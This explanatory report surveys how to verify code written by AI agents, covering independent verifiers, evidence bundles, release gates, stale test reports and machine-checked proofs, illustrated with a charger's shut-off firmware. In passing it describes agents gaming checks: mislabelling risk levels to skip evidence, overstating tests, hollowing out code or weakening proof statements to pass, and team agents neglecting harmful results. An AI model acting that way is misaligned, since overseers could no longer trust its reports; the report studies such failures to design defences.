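The two-stage verifier caught 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, the builder's tests did better on one, and the two tied on the other 34. A split of 11 to 1 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006), but it comes from only 12 faults. On the loan service, the builder and the fresh verifier caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

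The payment service must not charge twice when a payment request times out and the customer tries again, so each request carries a key that identifies it. The specification ties the key to the user. The builder implemented this correctly but never tested it. One planted fault tied the key to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again could be charged twice. The builder's tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten chances, while the two-stage verifier caught them in six.

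The verifier also asked about gaps in the specification, raising at least one open question in 91% of runs when it worked from the specification alone. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the first service. The fresh Sonnet verifier raised two of them in at least three runs out of five, and the builder raised neither. For the charger, a question such as "what does the processor read when the wire snaps?" could be more useful than many extra tests.

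### When the checking goes wrong

The table's last two columns come from a second scoring, because the original test harness (the software that runs the tests) had a defect. It called every test without inputs, so tests that run through a list of inputs crashed even on a correct program. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had looked invalid. In the original run, a rule that any failed test blocks release would have stopped 14 of the 15 correct programs that the two-stage verifier checked.

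The defect was found because the builder objected. It left its code unchanged and replied that the complaints came from the verifier's own tests, which had been called without their arguments. This is a good reason to let the builder respond, as long as someone else decides who is right.

Even with the defect corrected, the rule would have blocked eight of 15 correct programs. Some of the verifier's tests required the service to accept passwords containing characters that a computer cannot encode, a case the specification left open. False oracles made up only about 1% or 2% of the verifiers' tests, but a suite contains many tests and a single failure blocks the program. A person therefore has to look at disputed failures, which takes some of the time the agents were supposed to save. Sion and April couldn't measure how often the rule would stop a bad program, because the builder never produced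 one.

### What one pair of models can show

GPT-5.5 caught no more faults than the builder's own tests. It did worse than the fresh Sonnet verifier on 13 faults and better on none. This is evidence against replacing this Sonnet verifier with this GPT verifier on similar work, but it is weak evidence about model diversity in general.

GPT-5.5 may write weaker tests than Sonnet 5.5, in which case the comparison measures skill rather than diversity. It may also have done less work, since its version of the experiment used about 70,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per service, compared with 126,000 for Sonnet's. A verifier's value depends on how many faults it finds and how often it misses the same faults as the builder, and testing one pair of models can't separate these effects.

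The experiment also didn't test whether a verifier from another provider protects against a shared misreading of the specification, which is the main reason to use one. The builder interpreted the specification correctly in all 15 runs, so there was no misreading to share. A proper test would need harder tasks that builders sometimes misread, and several models in each role.

Even then, pooling models may bring only modest gains, as it did when Egashira and colleagues combined the test suites of three models. For now, the evidence supports giving the verifier a fresh context and writing the tests before it sees the code. Beyond that, the evidence is stronger for using a different method of checking than for using a different brand of model.

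### Can a weaker model check a stronger one?

Companies may want an older or smaller model as the verifier because it costs less. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried six such models as reviewers of changes that GPT-5.4 had made to real Python projects. Of 154 changes, 101 were defective according to the projects' hidden tests, and the most common defect was an omission.

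In one case, GPT-5.4 was asked to make a database query reject any value other than true or false. It added a check that the value was in the list (True, False), along with a test, but the query still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to True. A reviewer who sees only the change can easily miss this error. When the smallest reviewer saw only the changed code, it accepted all nine changes that had something missing.

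The researchers then gave the reviewers an organised but unchecked summary of the changed code, the requirements and possible omissions. In a separate condition, the reviewers saw the results of the hidden tests. The table shows results for four of the six reviewers on 122 changes.

| Reviewer | Bad changes rejected, unchecked summary | Good changes rejected, unchecked summary | Bad changes rejected, test results | Good changes rejected, test results |
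|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72 billion) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the unchecked summary, the reviewers could barely tell good changes from bad ones, and Llama rejected a larger share of the good changes than of the bad. Model size was a poor predictor of performance. Reviewers did far better with the test results, but those are nearly enough to determine the answer, and nobody has them when accepting new work. Guo and colleagues present performance with the test results as an upper limit on what a weak reviewer could do with reliable evidence.

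They also built a system that works without the hidden tests. It looks for errors that the change introduced and generates its own test, which it keeps only if the original code fails it. Unresolved cases go to the Llama reviewer. This system rejected 76% of the bad changes but also 66% of the good ones. When it accepted a change because a generated test passed, it was right only 30% of the time. About 26% of all the changes were good, so passing a generated test was little evidence that a change was good. A company could use a weak model to read reliable test results, but it shouldn't expect the same model to make up for not having them.

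### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Some companies give a job to a team of agents and count the agents' reviews of one another as independent checks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on two software tasks. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data supplied, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

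Each team had a manager agent that split the job into eight parts and eight coding agents that worked under it. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and at most about five for two less capable models. On the other task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. How a model performs alone or in one kind of team is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

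Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data. They noticed harmful results less often and were less likely to fix the ones they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. In their statistical analysis, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. The link was weaker for the recommender. All the models came from Anthropic, and another AI model judged the behaviours from the agents' transcripts.

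Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everything. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The most effective approach was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

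That safety lead is not an independent verifier. Under Koch's scheme, an agent that can change the artefact falls short of I3, and Sion and April warn that a verifier that makes repairs becomes a second builder. In a charger project, one agent might write the sensor code and another the switching code, and each could finish its part without anyone timing the whole shut-off. A safety lead would time it and fix any faults it found. The company would still need somebody outside the team, who cannot edit the firmware, to measure the 100 ms shut-off on the finished charger.

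## What belongs in an evidence bundle, and when does an item count?

Suppose an outside engineer measures the shut-off time on 20 finished chargers and sends the company a spreadsheet. The person who decides on acceptance still has to work out what the measurements establish. The engineer may have tested last week's firmware, or tested shut-off for an overheated cell but not for a lost signal. The evidence bundle keeps such records together, but the company also needs rules for deciding which of them count.

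### The contents of a bundle

In *Agentic Agile-V*, Koch recommends a minimum bundle of seven items. The right-hand column gives an invented example of each for the charger.

| Item | Example for the charger |
|---|---|
| Task brief and requirement identifiers | The request for shut-off firmware, citing CHG-1 and CHG-2 |
| The agent's plan and the affected files | A plan to change the sensor and switching code, with a list of four files |
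| Commands and test results | The build server's log of every compiler and test run |
| Summary of the changes and known remaining risks | "Treats readings below −30 °C as a lost signal. Does not detect a corroded connector." |
| Links from acceptance criteria to tests | CHG-2 to SW-4 to a new test, T-5, which imitates a snapped wire |
| Reviewer's decision and follow-up actions | A named engineer's approval, with a request for a corrosion test |
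| A way to undo the change or recover from it | The previous firmware image and instructions for reinstalling it |

Firmware and hardware need further records, such as the compiler version and the board revision.

The brief comes first because Koch wants agents to work from a short, reviewed document rather than a long chat. A chat contains assumptions that people later dropped, and a reviewer can't easily tell which instruction led to a particular change. The agent writes the plan and the summary itself, so both are only claims, but an agent that reports it doesn't detect a corroded connector saves the reviewer some work.

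Koch asks for the full bundle only at the upper two of the four risk levels, labelled R0 to R3.

| Level | Typical work | Evidence | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, exploratory | Throwaway prototype, draft script | A quick run, without passwords for live systems | Optional review |
| R1, routine | Documentation, small clean-up | Targeted tests, automatic style and type checks, a summary of the changes | Normal code review |
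| R2, production | New feature, bug fix, database change | Regression tests, security checks, a plan for undoing the change | Mandatory approval by a reviewer |
| R3, high assurance | Security, payments, medical products, firmware, hardware | Traced requirements, independent tests, an audit record, and simulation, formal checks or hardware trials where they apply | Explicit sign-off and a release gate |

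An agent that could set its own risk level could avoid most of the evidence requirements by labeling a firmware change as a small clean-up. In the later paper *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, Koch therefore takes the risk level from a source the agent can't edit.

### Agreeing on the evidence before the work starts

A bundle can contain all seven items and still have weak tests. Sion and April propose deciding in advance how strong the tests must be, in a document they call a verification contract. For each requirement, it lists guarantees, which are claims that a test could prove false, and the evidence needed to support them. A person approves the contract before the agent writes any code, so the agent can't adjust the claims to suit what it built. An entry for the charger might look like this.

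| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | CHG-2: the current stops within 100 ms of losing the signal |
| First guarantee | The current stops in time after a snapped wire, a short circuit or a failed sensor input |
| Second guarantee | The firmware never treats a missing signal as a valid temperature |
| Required evidence | Timed shut-offs on 20 chargers for each fault, and tests that kill every mutant of the signal check |
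| Open question | May the charger restart by itself when the signal returns? |

An agent may draft the contract, but it has to list gaps in the specification as open questions for a person to answer. The agent would have known whether to write `resume_charging` if the company had answered that question in advance. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the amount of code, so a person can still read it when the program is too long to review line by line.

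After checking the program, the verifier produces an assurance report. It marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and states which techniques support that status and how strongly. In Sion and April's illustration, a document service follows its rule about who may read a file, but retrying a payment creates a second transaction. The report marks simultaneous retries on several servers as not verified because the test environment doesn't model them. It recommends blocking the release, but a person makes the final decision.

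The "not verified" entries may be the most useful part, since a list of passing tests leaves them out. For the charger, one entry might be "shut-off with a corroded connector". Sion and April avoid an overall trust score because nobody has shown how to combine, say, a mutation score and a fuzzing result into one number.

Both documents are still proposals. In their experiment, Sion and April gave the verifiers the specification directly and produced no contracts or reports. They say a study with real users is needed to find out whether assurance reports improve release decisions.

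Salesforce has tried something similar on a small scale. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a table that links each success criterion to the code and test evidence for it. The company's agents also sort their open questions, looking up those the codebase can answer and asking a person about matters of judgement.

For one feature of an app-design tool, the team had to decide only one question: when a user disconnects a data field, should the system clear the whole value or keep its fixed text? The team chose to clear it, which contradicted another part of the draft specification, so the agents updated the success criteria and tests before continuing. This account comes from the company itself, covers only this feature and one other task, and doesn't include a comparison with the company's usual process.

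### Six steps from a file to a release

Koch's later paper lists six conditions, each stricter than the one before. The examples show how the engineer's spreadsheet, or the release it supports, could fail each condition.

| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The record exists | Nobody uploaded the spreadsheet |
| Complete | The record has all its required parts | It doesn't name the firmware version |
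| Sufficient | Trusted evidence covers everything the claim needs, and none of it contradicts the claim | It covers overheating but not a lost signal |
| Admissible | The evidence applies to this exact version and these rules, and is current and independent enough | It describes version 1.3, but the company is releasing 1.4 |
| Eligible | Every claim, approval and exception that this gate requires is in order | The measurements are fine, but nobody has signed off the release |
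| Authorised | A last check immediately before the release succeeds | Somebody has replaced the firmware file since the sign-off |

Many teams check only the first two conditions, because software can easily confirm that a file exists and has the right fields. The third condition requires most of the engineering judgement.

### What a source can establish

In Koch's scheme, every source of evidence has a profile that lists the properties it can establish. The agent can't edit the profiles. If an item of evidence e claims to show certain properties, only those that also appear in its source's profile count:

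Trusted(e) = Claimed(e) ∩ Profile(source of e)

A claim c needs a set of properties, Req(c). The evidence is sufficient when two conditions hold:

1. Req(c) ⊆ the union of Trusted(e) over all passing items e that support c.
2. No item of evidence for c reports a failure or an error.

The claim that the charger stops the current within 100 ms of losing the signal is true only if the firmware responds correctly to a lost signal and the real circuit board stops the current in time.

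The agent submits a unit test, which runs one function by itself on a desktop computer. The test feeds in a reading of −40 °C and confirms that the function orders a shut-off. Because the function finished in 2 ms, the agent records the test as showing both properties. But a desktop computer has a different processor and no charging circuit, so the profile for unit tests doesn't include timing on the real board. The formula would drop the timing property and keep the other. Koch's strict version rejects the whole record, so an agent gains nothing by overstating its evidence.

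The agent resubmits the test as evidence for the first property only. An engineer then cuts the sensor wire on a real charger and times the current, which is a trusted way to establish the second property. Together, the two items cover the claim.

Now suppose the engineer repeats the measurement on 20 chargers. Nineteen stop in time and one takes 130 ms. Under Koch's rule, this 95% pass rate leaves the claim unsupported, because no number of passes can cancel a failure. Even if the timer was faulty, somebody has to establish that and measure again before the claim can count. Pandey describes a similar rule at Salesforce, where an AI judge may downgrade a passing result but can't upgrade a failed one.

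The rule causes problems when the tests themselves go wrong, as in Sion and April's experiment, where a defective harness crashed valid tests. They recommend that test software reject evidence it can't execute instead of reporting that the program failed. The program would still lack that evidence, but people would know to repair the tests rather than the program.

The profiles also have to be correct. If someone adds real-board timing to the profile for desktop tests, the formula will approve a slow charger. Gorinevski's Nidus uses a simpler version of the same idea by accepting test results only from registered sources.

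### Tying evidence to one version

Koch identifies firmware by its digest, a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. A version number is a poor identifier because somebody can change the file and forget to change the number. Changing a single character in the file changes the digest, and with a good method nobody can find two files that share one. If the digest in the engineer's spreadsheet matches that of the file going to the factory, the engineer tested that file.

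A second digest covers the acceptance rules. Suppose somebody raises the limit to 150 ms after the 130 ms result. The digest of the rules changes, so the old measurements no longer match it and the failure can't become a pass unnoticed. Koch freezes the requirements and criteria once verification begins. People may still decide that 150 ms is safe, but the new limit applies to the next round of verification.

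Evidence can also go out of date while the product stays the same. Each item therefore lists what it depends on, such as a requirement, a compiler, a piece of test equipment or the AI model that performed a review. A new compiler would make the shut-off measurements out of date, since it can change the speed of the firmware, but it wouldn't affect an engineer's approval of CHG-2. The company may reuse an item only if its list is complete and nothing on it has changed. If nobody knows what an item depends on, the company has to retest more, so poor records could make this rule expensive.

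*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how MewDesign, which sells an AI design tool, ties approvals to exact versions. A person uses fixed wording to approve one plan and, later, one exact commit (a saved version of the code). In one case, the system didn't accept a reply that added text to the approval phrase, and work began only after an exact reply two hours later.

The reason for the company's strictness became clear later in the same job. After the earlier version had passed its tests, a review led to further changes, and the system discarded the old approval and evidence. When it examined the new version, the automatic checks had passed, but they were for an outdated state of the code, so the system stopped.

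Pang and colleagues audited records from three days in July 2026 and found five changes that had each been locked to one exact version for testing. Three went on to the test environment, and two stopped before merging. All the authors work for MewDesign, and the audit had no comparison group, so it shows that a company can work this way but not that doing so catches more faults.

### When old evidence breaks a good program

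Stale evidence can also do harm before anything reaches the gate, because agents use test reports to decide what to change. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave models correct solutions to 27 short Python tasks and let them revise each program or leave it alone, running every task five times under each condition. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, broke 4 of 135 correct programs when given a current test report and 34 when given a failure report from an earlier, wrong version.

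One task required a cipher that shifted each letter by 4 places. The earlier version had shifted them by 12, and a report about that version led a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to change the shift back to 12 in all five runs. The test values in the report were correct only for the earlier version, which had since been replaced.

Some of the damage came simply from adding text to the prompt. When the researchers replaced the old report with neutral filler of the same length, the larger model broke 17 programs. The difference between old reports and filler was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger one might notice the mismatch. But it takes little work to guard against the problem by storing the digest with each report and withholding from the agent any report whose digest doesn't match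 the current code.

Gao and colleagues also give a formula for when another revision is likely to do harm. Let q be the chance that the program is already correct, α the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. One more revision changes the chance of having a correct program by

(1 − q)α − qβ

With current reports, the larger model repaired 120 of 135 wrong programs, so α is about 0.89. Since β is about 0.03, the expression is negative when q is above 97%. With figures like these, an agent should keep working on a doubtful program but leave a thoroughly tested one alone. This is another reason not to let an agent tidy up the charger's firmware after the bench tests.

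### Exceptions and the final check

Sometimes a company has to ship without all the evidence it wanted. Koch distinguishes several decisions that people often treat as the same. A waiver suspends a criterion for a limited purpose and time. A concession accepts a known fault in a particular case, and a dispensation lets somebody meet an obligation later. Accepting a remaining risk means accepting the possible consequences while acknowledging that the check failed. Deferring an item leaves it unresolved, so the release can't go ahead.

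If the charger company waives the corrosion test for a trial batch of 200 units, the gate records the result as "waived", not "pass", so anyone planning the full production run can see that the test is still missing. Some checks can never be waived, such as the check that the evidence matches the artefact, because without it no one can tell what the rest of the evidence describes.

The gate produces a receipt that gives its decision and reasons. Hours or days may pass before anybody acts on it, and meanwhile an agent might rebuild the firmware or a manager might withdraw the approval. Just before release, Koch's system would therefore compare the digests again and confirm that the approval is still valid, covers this action and hasn't already been used for another release.

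A release command may fail or time out. At MewDesign, a server once accepted a request to install new software while the old version was still running. Pang and colleagues report that the system now checks which version is running, and whether it works, before recording the job as complete.

### What a signed attestation proves

An attestation is a signed record of how, when and from what an artefact or test result was produced. In-toto, an open framework for recording the steps in making software, defines one widely used format. Under its *Statement layer specification*, a statement contains a list of one or more artefacts with their digests, the type of claim, and the claim itself. For the charger, a statement might record that the build server produced a firmware file with a certain digest from a certain commit. Anyone with the right key can use the signature to check who made the statement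 and whether it has been altered since.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for such build records. Its *Build* track has four levels. L0 has no requirements, and L1 requires a record of how the package was built, which mostly helps catch mistakes. At L2, a hosted build service signs the record, which guards against tampering after the build. L3 requires a build service with stronger protection against tampering during the build.

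Suppose the agent wrote 65 °C instead of 60 °C as the charger's limit. A build service at L3 will compile that mistake and sign an accurate record of the build. The record is useful because it traces the file that the factory installs back to the code that people reviewed, but it isn't evidence that the limit is right. Koch, writing in terms of profiles, likewise says that a build attestation can establish a file's origin but not that the file meets its requirements or that a person with authority approved it. Signing a test result also doesn't make the test stronger.

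### Hard evidence, soft evidence and activity logs

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls evidence hard when a fixed procedure can accept or reject it by checking something outside the agent. Rerunning the tests or comparing two copies of a database gives hard evidence. An agent's explanation of why its code must be correct is soft evidence, because it is only as good as the agent's reasoning. The paper examined the documentation of 12 public agent systems, and only two described a gate that required something like hard evidence before accepting finished work.

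Hard evidence can be weak. Rerunning the four tests that missed the error in the 65 °C limit gives hard evidence only that the firmware passes those tests.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, use a finer scale, and the software that runs the agent assigns the grades. A question with no answer is "open". It becomes "filled" when the agent writes an answer, "cited" when the answer refers to a line of code that exists, and "witnessed" when the software itself runs the program and observes the result. If an agent writes "I cut the wire and the current stopped", the answer is only filled. A cited line can exist without supporting what the agent says about it.

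He and colleagues tested the system on possible bugs in existing code. Their agents demonstrated a real failure in 293 of 475 places where a program might crash by using a missing value, compared with 253 for agents with ordinary command-line access. Of 117 possible resource leaks, where a program fails to release something it has finished using, their agents confirmed 62 and the others confirmed 58. Each confirmed bug comes with an input that reproduces it, so a developer doesn't have to trust the agent's description. The remaining cases are unresolved, because failing to trigger a bug doesn't show that there isn't one.

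Agents also leave logs of the files they read, the commands they ran and the changes they made. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these logs to find decisions that deserve a closer look. It mentions a project to translate more than a million lines of COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java. If the new program behaves differently from the old one, the log might help show whether the agent misread the old rule or never looked it up.

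A log can't show that a decision was right. If the charger's log shows that the agent never opened the thermistor's datasheet, an engineer has good reason to test sensor faults first. But even if the agent did open the datasheet, it may have misunderstood it. Ullrich and colleagues present reading logs as an idea for discussion and haven't tested whether it finds more faults than simpler checks.

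### What happens when systems enforce the rules

Koch has implemented much of the admission scheme in software and checked it on prepared cases, but not with agents doing real work. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a system in which a read-only verifier decides whether to accept an agent's claim to have finished. They present it as a design case study, not a benchmark.

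Three studies compare agents with and without strict gates. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that lets work advance only with current evidence about the exact code. Gao and colleagues tested a guard that accepts a change only if it passes extra tests, and otherwise keeps the last good version. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more elaborate system that checks the identity of every task, report and approval.

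| Study | Outcome | Without the strict gate | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-or-Stop | Visible tests passed but hidden tests failed | 31 of 1,800 | 2 of 1,800 |
| Looping Is Not Reliability | Correct programs broken | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Looping Is Not Reliability | Wrong programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| LoopSkill | Tasks solved | 14 of 20 | 7 of 19 |

Huang and colleagues deliberately introduced problems into the runs counted in the first row. They also tried adding a reviewer but letting the agent continue without its approval, which used nearly the same amount of computing as the full gate. That left 14 bad outcomes in 1,800, so most of the remaining improvement seems to come from making the review binding. The system also rejected all 18 kinds of tampered evidence they tried. The experiment covered 24 tasks and one family of models, and even the loosest control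 produced the bad outcome in less than 2% of these runs.

The benefit of Gao and colleagues' guard was less clear. All 13 broken programs came from three tasks, so the improvement could be chance. The guard also rejected some useful repairs, and it missed the researchers' preset goal of reducing unsafe completions without losing more than five percentage points of correct ones. They tried similar rules on 24 bugs from real projects, but the agents finished so few of the jobs that the results are weak evidence of whether the rules work.

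A simpler gate did much better in a separate analysis of 900 repair attempts by the smaller model. When the system accepted a program as soon as the model declared it finished, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. Requiring the program to pass the visible tests as well cut this to 2.4%. The share of attempts that ended with an accepted, correct program also rose, from 70.3% to 77.8%, because some attempts continued instead of stopping too early. Even a basic check can therefore improve both safety and output compared with relying on an agent's claim that it has finished.

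LoopSkill shows how badly a stricter system can fail. Each job had a 30-minute limit. An ordinary agent solved 14 of 20 tasks, an agent with a separate reviewer solved 11 of 19, and LoopSkill solved 7 of 19. None of LoopSkill's 19 jobs completed the official process, including the seven with correct code. Eight failed because of a mismatch or formatting error in the reports about the code, and six because the system couldn't start properly or confirm the identity of a task.

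Zhao and colleagues think the main problem was that the language model had to copy long identifiers, choose among several digests and fill in forms with exact field names, and one small mistake could block good work. They recommend keeping the checks but letting ordinary software fill in everything it can compute. The researchers cut the study short after seeing early results, so the comparison is exploratory, and half an hour may be too short for such a system to show a benefit. Still, the recommendation seems sound, because a build server can copy a digest without error and there is little reason to ask a language model to do it.

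A gate that works well at first can also decay, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes two ways. A stale gate starts to reject good work because its reference data is out of date, which people notice and complain about. A hollow gate still runs its checks, but they no longer constrain anything because of changes elsewhere, so nobody has a reason to complain.

Suppose T-5 imitates a snapped wire by changing the voltage on the processor's third input. A new circuit board moves the sensor to the fifth input, where the test bench has nothing connected. The firmware detects a missing sensor and stops the current whatever T-5 does, so the test always passes. The company could discover this by running T-5 on firmware without the check for a snapped wire, where the test ought to fail. *Bounded Loops* proposes a study that would repeat this kind of exercise over the life of a codebase, to see whether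 each gate still catches the bad work it once caught.

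## When can a machine-checked proof stand in for testing and review?

Even an enormous test suite leaves most inputs untried, but a proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, somebody states a property of a program in a precise mathematical language and proves that the program has it. In a machine-checked proof, another program, called a proof checker, confirms every step.

### An untrusted producer and a small checker

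*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating system can run programs from strangers inside its kernel, where one bad program can take over the whole computer. Each program must come with a proof that it is safe. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) presents this as a general method with four steps.

1. The consumer, who will run the code, publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each.
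2. The producer writes the code and derives a formula from it, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The producer then proves the formula.
3. The consumer derives the same formula from the code it received and checks the proof against it.
4. If the proof is valid, the consumer runs the code without further safety checks.

The third step prevents the producer from proving something easier than the required claim. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if a changed program still passes, it still obeys the policy.

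The consumer therefore doesn't have to rely on the producer's honesty or skill for the property in the policy. Necula pointed out that a signature can't achieve this, because even trusted people make mistakes. The consumer still has to trust the policy and the checker, but the checker can be small and fast because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that machine-checked proof suits language models especially well. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand.

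### A contract for the charger

Suppose the charger's firmware has a function called `decide`, which receives a temperature reading r in whole degrees and returns "on" or "off". A contract for it could have two lines:

- Requires: r is between −60 and 200.
- Ensures: if r > 60 or r < −30, the result is "off".

The first line is what the function may assume, and the second is what it must guarantee. The agent writes a function that returns "off" if r > 60 or r < −30, and "on" otherwise. A tool then derives a statement to prove for each of the function's two paths.

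- When r > 60 or r < −30, the function returns "off", as the contract demands.
- When r is from −30 to 60, the function returns "on". The contract demands "off" only outside this range, so this path meets it too.

Suppose the agent wrote 65 instead of 60, the same mistake that passed four tests with full MC/DC coverage. The second path then covers readings from −30 to 65, and at 63 the function returns "on" where the contract requires "off". The formula is false, so it has no valid proof, and a sound checker will reject any proof of it the agent submits.

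A tester could run this small function on all 261 readings. Proof is more useful when the result also depends on earlier readings. Ten raw sensor readings in a row have more combinations than any computer could test, while a proof might need only a few extra steps.

### Credit for proof in aviation, and what it used to cost

DO-333, which RTCA and EUROCAE published alongside DO-178C in 2011, explains how developers can use formal analysis to meet objectives usually met by reviews or tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and the developer must justify every assumption.

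A proof doesn't run any code, so the usual coverage measures don't apply. Instead, the developer shows that the requirements are complete, and looks for unintended data flows and for code that serves no requirement. If the proof is about source code, the developer also needs evidence that the compiler preserved the proved property. The developer always has to do some testing on the real computer as well.

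For the charger, this approach could replace the unit tests of `decide` and much of its code review, but someone would still have to cut the sensor wire in a bench test. Airbus began replacing some unit tests with proofs in the early 2000s, before DO-333 existed.

Machine-checked proofs were rare because few companies would pay for one on an ordinary product. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires. Building it took about two person-years and verifying it took about 20, a rate of roughly 435 lines per person-year. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

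### Proofs for 123 libraries

Agents have sharply reduced the expert labour needed for machine-checked proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Writing a specification for each library would have taken people a long time, so the project reused the fuzz harnesses that many open-source libraries already have. A fuzz harness is a short program that passes a fuzzer's generated input to the library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turned 239 of these harnesses into theorems.

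The project compiled each harness and its library into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It included checks that make the program crash after an invalid memory access or an operation that the C language leaves undefined. Software then combined this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generated the statement to prove:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally

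The proofs rule out memory errors and failed assertions (checks that the programmer wrote into the code) for every operating system response and memory layout that the models allow. Some harnesses also compress data, decompress it and check that it is unchanged, so their proofs cover that too.

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, and Rocq's checker accepted or rejected them. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, and nobody needs to read it.

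When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library, the software generated a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proved that instead. The proof then applies only to the patched version. An agent could abuse patching by changing a program until it does nothing and so can't crash. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch.

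The work uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. It also reports a stronger kind of result, a proof by Claude that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its data format.

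### Writing the program and the proof together

In the library project, the code came first, but an agent can also start from a formal specification and write both the program and its proof. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested this on more than 12,000 specifications. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus, and 27% in Lean. Dafny's tools find much of the proof automatically, Verus works with Rust code, and Lean requires the author to supply more of the proof. Most of the tasks were small, and the models are now more than a year old.

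Later work is more ambitious. OpenNET reports that the Anthropic project also generated an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used agents to prove security properties of the large library behind the Signal messaging app, including that the two parties can authenticate each other. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified machine code. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, and a separate agent wrote the specifications under human guidance.

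The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that somebody has to trust. That is only 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but still a lot to review. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the cryptography company Succinct, reports that writing the trusted definitions was harder than writing the proofs.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

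Suppose whoever wrote the charger's contract typed "and" instead of "or":

- Requires: r is between −60 and 200.
- Ensures: if r > 60 and r < −30, the result is "off".

A contract that makes a promise only for temperatures both above 60 and below −30 is vacuously true, because no such temperature exists. Firmware that returns "on" for every reading satisfies this contract, and an agent could write a valid proof of that in a line or two.

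AI systems make this kind of mistake when they translate ordinary language into formal statements. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that includes deliberately false mathematics. One false statement was "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). In its translation, the system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement was provable even though the original was false.

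Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose formal statements compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in writing specifications and so has a commercial interest in this point, but the distinction between compiling and matching the intended meaning is sound. An agent rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statements it has to prove.

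A proved theorem can be useful and still cover less than its readers suppose. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads a stream of data in pieces. Its fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and a proof shows that this never crashes. The proof doesn't cover a second read, which can run past the end of the stream because the library limits each read to the total length instead of the length that remains. For example, a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream would copy 16 bytes from beyond its end.

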